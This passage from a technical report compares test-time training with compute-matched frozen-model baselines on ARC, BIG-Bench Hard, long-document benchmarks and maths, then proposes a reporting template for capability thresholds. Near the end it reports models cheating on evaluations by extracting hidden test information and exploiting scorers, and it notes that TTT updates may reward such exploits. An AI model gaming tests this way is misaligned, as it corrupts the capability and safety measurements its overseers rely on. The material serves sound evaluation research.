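| 1.7B, benchmarks equal | 28.5 | 23.6 | 35.4 |
| 1.7B, questions equal | 41.6 | about 26 | 37.9 |
| 4B, benchmarks equal | 46.7 | 40.8 | 57.6 |
| 4B, questions equal | 55.0 | 36.6 | 55.9 |

When questions are weighted equally, the smaller frozen model wins in both tiers, and the larger frozen model is less than a point behind in the Minority tier. TheoremQA accounts for most of the change because it contributes nearly half the questions and the frozen models do well on it. A lead that depends on which average is used is not secure, since neither average is the single correct choice.

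The long run also used much less compute. By the 2N rule, generating 16,384 tokens with a model of 1.7 billion weights takes about 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOPs, excluding attention. Wu and colleagues' figure for sampling one solution, 8.8 × 10¹³, is a more cautious estimate. The matched budget of 1.05 × 10¹⁵ would therefore cover 12 to 19 long runs. Even excluding the compute for the eight solutions, TTT-Consolidate's remaining work uses enough for four to six long runs.

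The obvious control is a vote over those runs, which Wu and colleagues did not report. They averaged repeated runs on the small benchmarks, so some of the answers needed for a vote already existed. But they used temperature zero throughout, so those answers would vary little, and a proper test would need new samples.

Zhao and colleagues' results suggest how such a vote might perform. Their vote over eight thinking attempts by the same 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 45.9% on AIME 2025, while TTT-Consolidate scored 36.6% in the None tier and 43.3% in the Minority tier. The vote used roughly a quarter of the matched budget, not counting attention compute. Its 2.6-point lead over the Minority tier is less than one AIME question, and the two studies used different settings. Still, these results give no sign that TTT-Consolidate would beat a frozen model that spent the whole budget on long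 reasoning.

The adapter and the long run also had different information. In the Minority tier, the adapter trained on solutions from several models, some much stronger than the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and up to three of those solutions were correct. When all 40 solutions to a question were wrong, Wu and colleagues used other advanced models and the answer key to correct some of them, so that the question could appear in tiers that need correct solutions. Any corrected solutions in the Minority tier would have given the adapter help that the long run lacked.

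In the None tier, the material was misleading. The frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 13.0% when it read the eight wrong solutions before thinking, compared with 28.5% without them. Training on the solutions lowered the score less than reading them did, but ignoring them worked best. A frozen arm with access to the same material should therefore be free to leave it out.

### What the gain belongs to

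Ordinary test-time training on the same solutions, with updates starting from an untrained adapter, barely worked when Wu and colleagues tried it on four of the mathematics benchmarks. The averages below are for the 1.7-billion-parameter model in the None tier.

| System | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained adapter, updated on the eight solutions | 4.9 |
| Meta-trained adapter, no updates | 6.4 |
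| Meta-trained adapter, updated on the eight solutions | 21.3 |
| Frozen model, one long run | 19.2 |

Meta-training and test-time updates produce the gain together but achieve little alone, so an evaluator can't expect it from a model that hasn't been meta-trained. The adapted model's two-point lead over the frozen model's long run comes entirely from Apex, where the adapted model solved two of 12 questions and the frozen model solved none. On the other three benchmarks, the frozen model is nearly three points ahead.

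Wu and colleagues used a supervised-aggregation control to check whether the adapter simply benefited from the stronger models' solutions during meta-training. They fine-tuned the model on the same questions, groups and target solutions, but had it read the eight solutions in its prompt instead of updating on them. The control model scored 10.2% in the Minority tier, against 35.4% for TTT-Consolidate, and 3.2% in the None tier, against 23.6%.

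This rules out the idea that the stronger models' solutions are enough by themselves. It is a weak test of whether reading can match updating, though, because the fine-tuning seems to have damaged the model. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored 17.2% in the Minority tier when it read the solutions and answered directly. Zhao and colleagues had more success training a model to combine solutions. Their version raised the AIME 2025 score from 44.9% to 50.0% using eight of the frozen model's own thinking attempts, and its weights stayed fixed during the test. They found that the training achieved little unless most solutions were right in some of the groups. Wu and colleagues deliberately weighted their training groups towards wrong solutions, which may have lowered their control's score.

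Their second reply is the control with eight separate adapters, each trained on one solution. It scored 11.7%, against 22.0% for the joint adapter. But meta-training had prepared the starting weights for groups of solutions, so an adapter trained on only one was at a disadvantage.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the adapter was just counting answers. In groups where most solutions were right, they swapped the final answers so that most became wrong, and left the reasoning unchanged. TTT-Consolidate's scores fell by 5 to 17 points, compared with up to 64 points for a model trained by reinforcement learning to read the solutions. The adapter evidently learns from the reasoning as well as the answers.

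These controls are good evidence that the updates carry useful information from the solutions into the adapter. But every system in them either updates weights or reads the selected solutions, so none can replace the missing vote over long runs. Speed may still be a reason to use the method. Given eight existing solutions, TTT-Consolidate took 25 seconds on one GPU to update and answer, while the frozen model took 55 seconds to read them and think for 16,384 tokens.

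## Tasks that bring their own training material: worked examples and long documents

An ARC puzzle comes with worked examples, and a question about a contract comes with the contract, whereas a competition question leaves a model only attempts at an answer to train on. TTT can train on the supplied material directly, but a frozen model can also use it from the prompt. The natural control is therefore a frozen model that has everything the adapted model trains on in its prompt and uses the rest of the compute budget for more attempts or longer reasoning.

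The rest of the budget can be large, because training a LoRA adapter takes about twice as much compute per token as reading, and test-time training usually goes over the material many times in different versions.

### Training and voting on ARC

Akyürek and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on all 400 puzzles in ARC's public evaluation set. It scored 18.3% with the worked examples in its prompt and 47.1% with test-time training. But only the second score used voting over transformed versions of each puzzle, so the 28.8-point gain combines the effects of weight updates and voting. The paper doesn't report a score for this model with voting but without test-time training.

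A second result suggests that the other components matter. BARC, another ARC system, already used TTT, and its neural model scored 39.3%. The same model scored 53.0% with Akyürek and colleagues' pipeline, which had a separate adapter for each puzzle, more transformations and a two-stage vote. Some of the 13.7-point improvement may have come from voting.

The comparison did not match compute either. TTT went through up to 250 exercises twice for each puzzle. If an exercise is about as long as the test prompt, training takes as much compute as reading the prompt 1,000 times:

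250 exercises × 2 passes × (4N / 2N) = 1,000 prompt readings

The adapted model's vote used only about a dozen predictions, so a frozen model given the same compute could have voted over hundreds of transformed versions of the puzzle, although most of those votes might have added little. The whole procedure took about seven minutes per puzzle on one A100 GPU.

The paper is also inconsistent about its smaller experiment on 80 puzzles. It gives the adapted one-billion-parameter model's result as 29% in one place and as 29 solved puzzles in another, which would be 36%.

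### Ten worked examples on BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 language and reasoning tasks, gives a cleaner test. Akyürek and colleagues gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model ten worked examples of each task. The frozen model scored 40.9% without the examples and 50.5% with them in its prompt. After TTT on the same ten examples, it scored 57.8%. Both methods used the most probable token at each step, without voting, so the 7.3-point gain comes from the weight updates. The gain is an average over five random choices of examples, with standard errors of about 0.4 points.

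The gain depended on how the model trained on the examples. When it trained on each question and answer separately, it scored 51.5%, only one point more than when it read the examples. The larger gain required training on exercises that hid one example's answer, as on ARC.

Compute was not matched here, but the gap is much smaller than on ARC because one adapter serves all the test questions in a task, usually 240. Suppose training makes one pass over the 40 shuffled prompts that the researchers used, and each question is as long as one example. In units of one example's length:

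Frozen reading = 240 questions × 11 = 2,640

Training = 40 prompts × 10 examples × 2 = 800

Matched frozen attempts per question = (2,640 + 800) / 2,640 ≈ 1.3

A server can also store the shared examples after reading them once. The frozen model's reading compute then falls to 250 units, and the matched budget rises to 4.2 attempts per question.

A few extra attempts might not recover seven points, but written reasoning could be a better use of the compute. Both arms answered without intermediate steps. Akyürek and colleagues found that TTT helped least on tasks that need step-by-step computation, and on one of these, evaluating Boolean expressions, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. The experiment is good evidence that training on ten examples beats reading them when the model has to answer immediately, but it didn't include a frozen arm that reads the examples and then reasons before answering.

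### Fifty-one seconds of training per puzzle

In *Product of Experts with LLMs*, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) started with models they had fine-tuned on synthetic versions of ARC's training puzzles, then added the other components of an ARC system one at a time. The table gives the percentage of the 400 public evaluation puzzles solved with two guesses.

| System | Llama, 3 billion parameters | NeMo-Minitron, 8 billion |
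|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 14.9 | 18.3 |
| + test-time training | 40.9 | 44.5 |
| + answers to 16 transformed versions | 52.9 | 62.5 |
| + rescoring across versions | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| + depth-first search | 61.4 | 71.6 |

To rescore a candidate answer, the model calculates its probability in 16 transformed versions of the puzzle and multiplies the results. A wrong answer may look plausible in one version but is less likely to look plausible in all of them. The depth-first search builds answers token by token and abandons any whose total probability falls below 9%.

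Only the second row of the table adds weight updates. For the larger model, the updates added 26.2 points, and the three components added after them contributed another 27.1. A frozen model could use all three components, but Franzen and colleagues tested them only after TTT. If they had added the updates last, the gain from updates might have been much smaller, or larger if the search works best with an adapted model. Running the complete system with TTT turned off would settle this.

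That run would need little extra time to be fair. Training took 51 seconds per puzzle on a consumer GPU, of about 188 seconds in total, so a frozen arm matched on time would have 37% longer for answering and search. More search might not help much, since lowering the search threshold to 0.5% made the adapted system take more than six times as long and raised its score only from 71.6% to 71.8%. It is not known how well the frozen model does with the ordinary search, and it might also search more slowly, because the method abandons fewer partial answers when the model is unsure.

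### What a contest's fixed budget controls

The ARC Prize contests limit hardware and running time, and teams divide that time among training, sampling and search as they like. *ARCANA* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2026 limits as four L4 GPUs for 12 hours, without internet access. Over 120 puzzles, that is 24 GPU-minutes per puzzle. A team that uses ten of those minutes for training has 14 left for answering, so the contest matches GPU time without anyone counting operations.

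Teams that used TTT have done well under these limits. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that 1,430 teams took part in 2024 and that TTT reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. For the 2025 contest, which moved to the harder ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 1,455 teams and a winning score of 24.03% by NVIDIA's NVARC team, with second and third place at 16.53% and 12.64%. It describes the top three entries as progress in TTT and in combining several predictions. Every team could have used its time on search with a frozen model instead, so these results are evidence that TTT is a good use of a small fixed budget.

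The evidence is indirect, though, because the entries also differ in their models, training data and search methods. NVARC used a four-billion-parameter model and large amounts of synthetic data, and the ranking doesn't show how it would have scored without updates. The limits also don't cover work done before the contest. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes 2024 entries that trained on ARC puzzles beforehand and did only the final adaptation inside the sandbox. And the hardware rules exclude the largest frozen models, which may be much better at working out a rule from the prompt.

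Zhang and colleagues report a more direct test on ARC-AGI-2. Their system, ARCANA, proposes programs and checks them against the worked examples. Before searching, it trains a LoRA adapter for 50 steps on the component that reads the grids. Without the adapter, ARCANA's score on 120 public puzzles fell from 35.8% to 28.3%, or by nine puzzles.

This result is not a reliable matched comparison, because there is no sign that the version without the adapter got the saved time for more search. Some of the paper's details are also hard to reconcile with other sources or with its own rules. It lists NVARC as having 660 million parameters instead of four billion, and it includes a system based on Grok-4 among those that ran offline on four L4 GPUs, which could hardly hold such a model. It mentions no official check of its 32.5% score on the semi-private puzzles, a hidden set the contest's organisers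 use to verify results.

### How the training budget changes an ARC score

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, measured how much scores depend on the amount of TTT. They tested two small models on ARC-AGI-1: VARC, which treats puzzles as images and has 18 million parameters, and TRM, which refines its answer repeatedly and has seven million. They defined the training budget B as:

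B = D × V × P

D is the number of worked examples, V is the number of transformed versions of the puzzle, and P is the average number of times the model sees each version. For a puzzle with three examples, the experiment compared budgets of 15,300 and 300,300, each with 51 or 1,001 versions. It tested each of these four settings with five amounts of pretraining.

The table shows the change from the lower to the higher budget. The pretrained models had been trained on 40 million examples, made from 51 versions of each training puzzle.

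| Model | Versions | Seconds per puzzle | Score without pretraining (%) | Score with pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VARC | 51 | 112 → 1,717 | 26.1 → 34.4 | 34.9 → 39.4 |
| VARC | 1,001 | 164 → 1,785 | 16.1 → 35.5 | 32.4 → 39.3 |
| TRM | 51 | 88 → 1,338 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 28.0 → 33.0 |
| TRM | 1,001 | 123 → 1,374 | 1.9 → 19.6 | 29.6 → 33.4 |

The higher budget did better in all 20 comparisons, with median gains of 6.1 points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM, but took 11 to 15 times as long. Each setting had only one run, so small differences mean little, though the overall direction is clear. Using more versions at the same budget helped TRM in nine of ten comparisons and VARC in only three.

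Pretraining was often a better use of compute than more TTT, even when the pretraining compute was divided among only 400 puzzles. Pretraining VARC took 86.5 GPU-hours, or 13 GPU-minutes per puzzle. With pretraining and the lower TTT budget, VARC scored 34.9% using a total of about 15 GPU-minutes per puzzle. Without pretraining, it took 29 GPU-minutes per puzzle to reach 34.4%. The difference was larger for TRM, which scored 28.0% using about eight GPU-minutes per puzzle with pretraining and 10.4% using 22 without it.

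The study has no frozen arm, and adding one would be difficult. VARC and TRM use the worked examples by training on them, so a frozen version would have no information about the puzzle's rule. The control has to be a different model that can take examples as input. *BDH-CQ* (2026) presents a 150-million-parameter model that learns from examples in context. It scored 29.5% on the same 400 puzzles in less than one second of GPU time per puzzle. Pretrained VARC scored 5.4 points more at its lower budget but took over 100 times as long, on an older GPU.

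Training data confounds this comparison. The in-context model trained on several extra collections of ARC-like puzzles, while Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck used only the original training set. Franzen and colleagues avoided most such collections because they might contain puzzles that mimic those in the evaluation set.

### Small adapted systems and large frozen ones

Frontier models cannot enter the contest, but they can attempt the same kind of puzzle. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports official leaderboard results for its own search system and for two other frozen entries. NVARC's score comes from the contest's private puzzles.

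| System on ARC-AGI-2 | Weights during the test | Score (%) | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | Updated | 24.0 | $0.20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Frozen | 54.2 | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Frozen | 54.0 | $30.57 |
| Modality-driven search | Frozen | 72.9 | $38.99 |

The frozen systems scored much higher but cost roughly 80 to 200 times as much. The table can't show which approach is more efficient, because it has no frozen result near $0.20 and no adapted one near $15. The models also differ enormously in size and original training. In early 2026, a large frozen model gave the highest score, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the table.

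Cost per puzzle is a rough measure of compute. When the search system's developers evaluated it on the public puzzles, it cost $19.69 per puzzle, about half the official figure. They blame most of the difference on failed calls to the model provider, and 84% of calls to GPT-5.2 failed in their run.

On the easier ARC-AGI-1, small adapted systems have been competitive on score as well as cost. Franzen and colleagues scored 71.6% at about two cents per puzzle, based on a rental price of 36 cents per GPU-hour. They report 82.8% at $17 per puzzle for OpenAI's frozen o3. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes two evolutionary searches with frozen models. A 2024 search evolved Python programs with Sonnet 3.5 and scored 53.6% for about $29. A 2025 search evolved written instructions with Grok-4 and scored 79.6% for $8.42.

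Frozen models have also become much cheaper. *BDH-CQ* lists GPT 5.6 Luna, on its low reasoning setting, at 34.2% for four cents in mid-2026. Franzen and colleagues' system scored twice as high for half the price, but on public puzzles, which can inflate scores. Akyürek and colleagues' best ensemble scored 61.9% on the public puzzles but 47.5% on the semi-private ones in official testing.

### Updating only the queries for long documents

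With a long document, the frozen model already has the material in its prompt, but it may fail to find the relevant passage. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, trace this to attention. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and combines their values, giving more weight to closer matches:

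α_j = exp(z_j) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Here z_j is the match between the query and token j's key, and α_j is the weight that token j receives. If m irrelevant tokens have match scores within Δ of the relevant one, the relevant token's weight is at most 1 / (1 + m e^(−Δ)). With Δ = 3, this limit is 17% for 100 distractors and 0.2% for 10,000. Bansal and colleagues call this score dilution. They argue that longer reasoning can't reliably fix it, because each new token attends to the document using the same model parameters.

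Ordinary TTT on a long document is expensive. Changing the weights that produce keys and values makes the stored ones out of date, so the model has to process the document again after every update. By Bansal and colleagues' estimate, one full training step uses as much compute as generating 1.2 tokens for each token in the document. Their method, query-only TTT (qTTT), avoids this:

1. Read the document once and store its keys and values.
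2. Pick a random span of 128 tokens and predict each next token, using the stored keys and values.
3. Update only the weights that produce queries.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 32 updates, then answer the question.

The qTTT paper includes a proof that an update can move a query towards the relevant key and away from the average of the others. But the proof assumes a loss that rewards attention to the relevant token, while in practice the model is trained to predict random parts of the document, with no indication of which part matters. The experiments give more direct support. In one, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model looked for a bug in about 10,000 tokens of code. With longer reasoning, attention to the relevant text was 0.12 and accuracy was 10.0%. With qTTT, they were 0.35 and 20.2%. With only 512 tokens of code, where attention is only slightly diluted, longer reasoning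 was more accurate, at 50.0% against 45.7%.

### How many reasoning tokens equal one adaptation

The matching rule follows from the compute for each token. Both arms read the document once, so that cost cancels out. Let T be the document's length, ℓ the number of layers, d the model's width and r the width of its feed-forward layers relative to d. Bansal and colleagues count one multiplication and one addition as a single operation:

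Generating a token ≈ 2ℓdT + (4 + 2r)ℓd²

Training on a token ≈ 2 × [2ℓdT + (2 + 2r)ℓd²]

The first term in each line is the compute for attention to the document, and the second is the compute for the rest of the model. The factor of 2 covers the forward and backward passes. The backward pass takes only as much compute as the forward pass because the stored keys and values need no gradients.

When the document is long, the attention terms dominate and the d² terms drop out. S updates on spans of k tokens then use as much compute as:

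Frozen reasoning tokens ≈ 2Sk = 2 × 32 × 128 = 8,192

The frozen model can split these tokens among several attempts, such as eight of 1,024 tokens each, because all the attempts can share the stored document.

The approximation slightly favours the frozen arm. For a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and r = 4, the full formula gives about 7,700 tokens with a 100,000-token document and 6,600 with a 10,000-token one. The approximation also assumes that every training token attends to the whole document, although a token in the middle attends only to the first half.

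### The FLOP-matched results

Bansal and colleagues report that qTTT improves the four-billion-parameter model's scores by 12.6 points on LongBench-v2 and 14.1 on ZeroSCROLLS, two benchmarks that test understanding of long texts. These headline gains are relative to a frozen model that answers without reasoning. In their matched comparison, they use the same model and give every frozen method except the one in the table's first row a total of 8,192 tokens.

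| Method | Tokens per attempt | LongBench-v2 (%) | ZeroSCROLLS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0 | 27.0 | 18.4 |
| One long attempt | 8,192 | 33.5 | 23.9 |
| Vote over 8 attempts | 1,024 | 36.6 | 28.2 |
| Vote over 16 attempts | 512 | 31.7 | 24.7 |
| Vote over 32 attempts | 256 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| Beam search, 8 beams | 1,024 | 33.5 | 26.0 |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 512 | 27.8 | 21.4 |
| Beam search, 32 beams | 256 | 16.4 | 15.3 |
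| qTTT | 32 updates instead | 39.7 | 32.5 |

The best frozen method in the table is the vote over eight attempts, and qTTT beats it by 3.1 and 4.3 points. These gains are much smaller than the headline figures, but they come from one of the few comparisons that count the compute used for weight updates and also give the frozen model several ways to use the compute.

Tuning the number of votes could narrow qTTT's lead a little further. The researchers used held-out questions to choose qTTT's learning rate from six values for each dataset, but the voting averages use the same number of attempts for every dataset. If the frozen arm used its best number of votes on each dataset, even if that number were chosen from the test scores, qTTT would still lead by about 2.1 points on LongBench-v2 and 3.7 on ZeroSCROLLS. The researchers did not try two or four attempts, which would have allowed longer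 reasoning in each.

The ZeroSCROLLS lead is less secure because some of the frozen scores look too low. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, the four-billion-parameter model scored 17.1% without reasoning and 7.5% with it. Both the smaller and the larger Qwen3 models did much better with reasoning, at 22.6% and 43.9%. The four-billion-parameter model may have run out of tokens or failed to put its answer after the required marker. If it had scored midway between the other two, the average for one long attempt would be about three points higher. Majority voting also makes little sense for the four of the eight ZeroSCROLLS datasets that require summaries, because no two summaries are likely to be the same.

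Each result comes from a single run, and some of the question sets are small. On LongBench-v2, qTTT had its largest lead over one long attempt on long dialogues, at 12.8 points. The scores there are consistent with a set of 39 questions, so the lead would be five questions. Still, qTTT also beat one long attempt on average with models of 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. With 32 billion parameters, it led on five of the six LongBench-v2 categories and lost on dialogues. The researchers tested voting and beam search only with the 4-billion-parameter model.

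### Timings and the frozen arm that reads in parts

Bansal and colleagues also timed the methods on one A100 GPU and concluded that qTTT, longer reasoning and voting take similar amounts of time at equal FLOPs. These are their figures for the four-billion-parameter model.

| Document length in tokens | Reading only (seconds) | With qTTT (seconds) | With matched reasoning (seconds) | Matched reasoning tokens |
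|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 14.6 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 1,365 |
| 32,000 | 58.5 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 341 |
| 128,000 | 233.8 | 247.5 | 247.4 | 85 |

The last column conflicts with the matching rule, which gives about 8,192 tokens for long documents. At the speeds in the table, generating 8,192 tokens would take about 82 seconds after an 8,000-token document and 22 minutes after a 128,000-token one, compared with 14 seconds for qTTT. If the smaller token counts are the correct match, the frozen model had far more compute than qTTT in the accuracy tests, which makes qTTT's lead more impressive than it looks. If the rule is correct, the two methods use the same number of FLOPs but take different amounts of time.

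The timings are suspiciously regular. The 32 updates take 13.66 seconds at all three lengths, although under the rule they need more compute as the document gets longer, and every reported spread is 4% of its mean. Bansal and colleagues may have extrapolated some of these times rather than measured them all. An evaluator who cares about speed should time both arms again at the token counts used in the accuracy tests.

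The comparison also lacks a frozen arm that reads the document in parts. Shorter parts contain fewer distractors, so this arm would address score dilution without any training. It would also use less compute, because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. By the paper's formula and with its example model, reading 100,000 tokens in ten parts takes about 28% as much compute as reading them all at once. The 32 updates add only about 8% to the compute for the full reading, so a frozen model with the same total compute could read in parts and have most of it left for notes, further searches and several attempts at the answer.

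Reading in parts would not suit every question. A model that checks each part of a program for a bug may report bugs in parts that have none, and some questions depend on facts that are far apart. But reading in parts is an obvious method for someone with a long document and no access to training, and qTTT's small lead over voting does not show that qTTT would beat it too.

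## Reporting the result and reading it against a capability threshold

Readers can recalculate TTT-Discover's compute because Yuksekgonul and colleagues published the number of attempts, their average length and the number of gradient steps. Readers can't do this when a report gives only two scores and the phrase "compute-matched". A safety assessor also can't tell from such a report whether a high score depended on training, a large budget or access to the scorer.

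### A reporting template

In an invented example, a developer tests a model with ten billion active weights on 200 software-security tasks. The developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards if the model scores 50% or more. Both arms of the test search with state reuse, and the adapted arm also trains a LoRA adapter on its own attempts. The unit of compute is one attempt, which processes 20,000 tokens and takes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs.

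The report should start with both curves. Costs include scoring.

| Budget per task, in units | FLOPs per task | Frozen score (%) | Frozen cost | Adapted score (%) | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ | 31 | $0.19 | 24 | $0.16 |
| 64 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 40 | $0.77 | 41 | $0.62 |
| 256 | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 46 | $3.07 | 54 | $2.50 |
| 1,024 | 4.1 × 10¹⁷ | 51 | $12.29 | 58 | $9.98 |
| 4,096 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 55 | $49.15 | not run | not run |

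Before the test, the developer set the budget for the main comparison at 256 units. At that budget, the adapted arm samples 64 attempts, trains on all of them and then samples 64 more. Sampling an attempt and training on it takes three units, and sampling alone takes one, so the total is 64 × 3 + 64 = 256. The rest of the report describes this comparison.

| What to report | Invented case |
|---|---|
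| Arms | The same search with and without weight updates |
| Information | Same prompt, tools and scorer feedback for both |
| Counting rule | 2N FLOPs per token for sampling, 4N for training, attention excluded |
| Tokens per task | Frozen: 5.1 million sampled. Adapted: 2.6 million sampled, 1.3 million trained on |
| Scorer calls per task | Frozen: 256. Adapted: 128 |
| Selection rule | Submit the attempt that passes the most visible tests; hidden tests decide the score |
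| Tuning | 30 trials per arm on 20 other tasks. Frozen: $1,840. Adapted: $1,500 |
| Other upfront costs | None; both arms start from the released weights |
| Seeds | Five full runs per task in each arm, with new training each time in the adapted arm |
| Gain at equal compute | 8 points, 95% interval 2.5 to 13.5 |
| Frozen-equivalent budget | About 2,900 units, or 11 times the adapted budget; the 95% interval starts at 2 times and has no upper limit |
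| Successes that exploit the scorer | Counted as failures. Counting them as successes gives 47% for frozen and 57% for adapted |

The frozen-equivalent budget (the compute at which the frozen model catches up) has no upper confidence limit because the frozen curve only just reaches 54% at its largest budget and would fall short in many bootstrap resamples. A summary that quotes only "11 times" would omit the equal-compute gain, which is more precise.

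Matching dollars instead of FLOPs would give the frozen arm 208 units and a score of about 45%, so the adapted model leads under either rule. The end of the frozen curve is the expensive part of the test. Five runs on each of 200 tasks cost about $49,000 at 4,096 units, compared with $3,070 at 256 units. A developer might reasonably run the 4,096-unit point only once per task, provided they disclose this in the report.

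### How Epoch, AISI and METR report budgets

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fixes a budget in advance for its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark. The benchmark has 68 mathematical conjectures, all open in August 2026 and most posed by Paul Erdős. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. The agent could use tools, saved notes and subagents, but it did not train the model.

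Only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved anything. Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with that model and report those results separately.

| | Benchmark run | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures solved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
| Attempts per conjecture | 1 | Varied |
| Limit per attempt | $300 and 72 hours | Varied, often larger |
| Total cost | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 |

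Spending 11 times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions, but these two points don't make a score-versus-compute curve, because the additional attempts changed the budget, the agent's configuration and the number of tries all at once. The cost of each solution is more informative. The model succeeded in all ten of its attempts at the two conjectures it solved on the benchmark, always for less than $300. Solutions to the other three conjectures cost between $363 and $1,384, so one attempt at the benchmark's limit would probably have missed them.

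Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) leaves the official score at 3% despite the extra solutions. Epoch's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) benchmark page also separates official runs, Epoch's other attempts and outside solutions. Across all three groups, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by October 29, 2026. A test-time training study could similarly report a score at a fixed budget and list the best results from any method separately.

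Even a simple dollar limit can fail if the prices behind it are wrong. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the agent's spending meter used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs from token counts and removed a solution that had cost $405. They could not fully correct the error, because the model had paced its work by the meter, which still showed about $140 left when the real budget had run out. This is another reason to report token counts as well as dollars.

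The UK's AISI varies the budget instead. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 frozen models on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. They plot the score reached by each token count. The count includes the tokens the model reads, writes and uses for reasoning, but excludes those used by a grading model, so a TTT study with a model-based scorer that uses a lot of compute would need a separate entry for it.

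They also separate runs with feedback from runs without it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it was not. Even the curves without feedback rely on oracle selection, because a run gets credit if any of its submissions was correct. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks.

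McFadyen and colleagues use a simple test for whether a curve has levelled off:

Slope at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

They call a curve flat if its slope is below one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, all six models were still improving at ten million tokens. AISI treats the score from a curve that is still rising as a lower bound. In the invented case, the frozen score rises four points over the last fourfold increase in compute, or 6.6 points per tenfold increase, so 55% is also a lower bound.

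The token limit can also determine whether a model crosses a threshold. AISI measures an 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the most advanced models from roughly 2 hours to 14. That increase would take them past an eight-hour threshold without any weight updates. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, however, because the longest task in the suite is 12 hours, according to AISI.

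METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, also reports time horizons, usually at 50% success. The hours measure how long the tasks take people, so they do not show how long the model ran or how much compute it used. METR (2026) gives three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which depend on how the analysis treats attempts that cheated, for instance by extracting hidden test information:

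| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Discard | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement and does not give a token, time or dollar budget for them in its summary. The scoring rule alone changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. The rule could matter even more under TTT, because updates that reward a high score make both successful exploits and legitimate solutions more likely. The template therefore includes the score under both treatments.

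### What the EU code and developers' reported practice cover

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's code, defines elicitation as enhancing a model so that an evaluation can measure the full range of capabilities that "can likely be attained". Signatories must at least match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. They must also match the tools and software the model will have in normal use.

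The code lists fine-tuning and changes to test-time compute as possible methods, but sets no amount for either. It requires compute budgets large enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, but gives no figure. Evaluation teams should also have access to the model's internals, including gradients, where appropriate. This access would help a team run TTT, but it may not include permission to change the weights.

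The code has no provision specifically on compute-matched controls. The closest one concerns internal validity, meaning that a result is accurate in its own test setting, and the code lists controlling for confounding variables as one way to show this. When a developer claims that weight updates raised a score, unequal compute is a confounding variable, so a matched control would be a natural way to meet the standard.

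The same list also includes preventing the use of test data in training. TTT trains on the test task by design, which could look like a violation. Such rules are meant to stop a model from learning the answers in advance, so the report should specify what data the adapter trained on and confirm that that data did not include the hidden answers.

Developers' reported practice was mostly about more attempts and longer reasoning. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about their models with the code's elicitation rule. It found relevant details for three:

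- **Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5:** flexible token limits in cyber tests, five attempts in a virology test, extended reasoning, and versions of the model trained not to refuse.
- **OpenAI, GPT-5:** 12 attempts on cyber challenges, and custom training "where relevant", without specifying which tests used it.
- **Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro:** 10 to 50 attempts on cyber tests, and either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours on machine-learning research tasks.

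The two Gemini schedules each run a frozen model for about 32 hours in total, one in many short attempts and the other in fewer long ones, so their running time is matched. None of the listed practices trains a model on the test task or gives a frozen model the compute that such training would use. The list covers reported tests, which may differ from what each developer's safety framework requires, and developers may have changed their practice since.

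Outside assessors may not be able to run an adapted arm. METR's list of what OpenAI provided for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation includes access to two versions of the model and its raw reasoning, but not fine-tuning access. An assessor without fine-tuning access can extend the frozen curve and should state that weight updates were not tested.

### Whether an adapted score counts against a threshold

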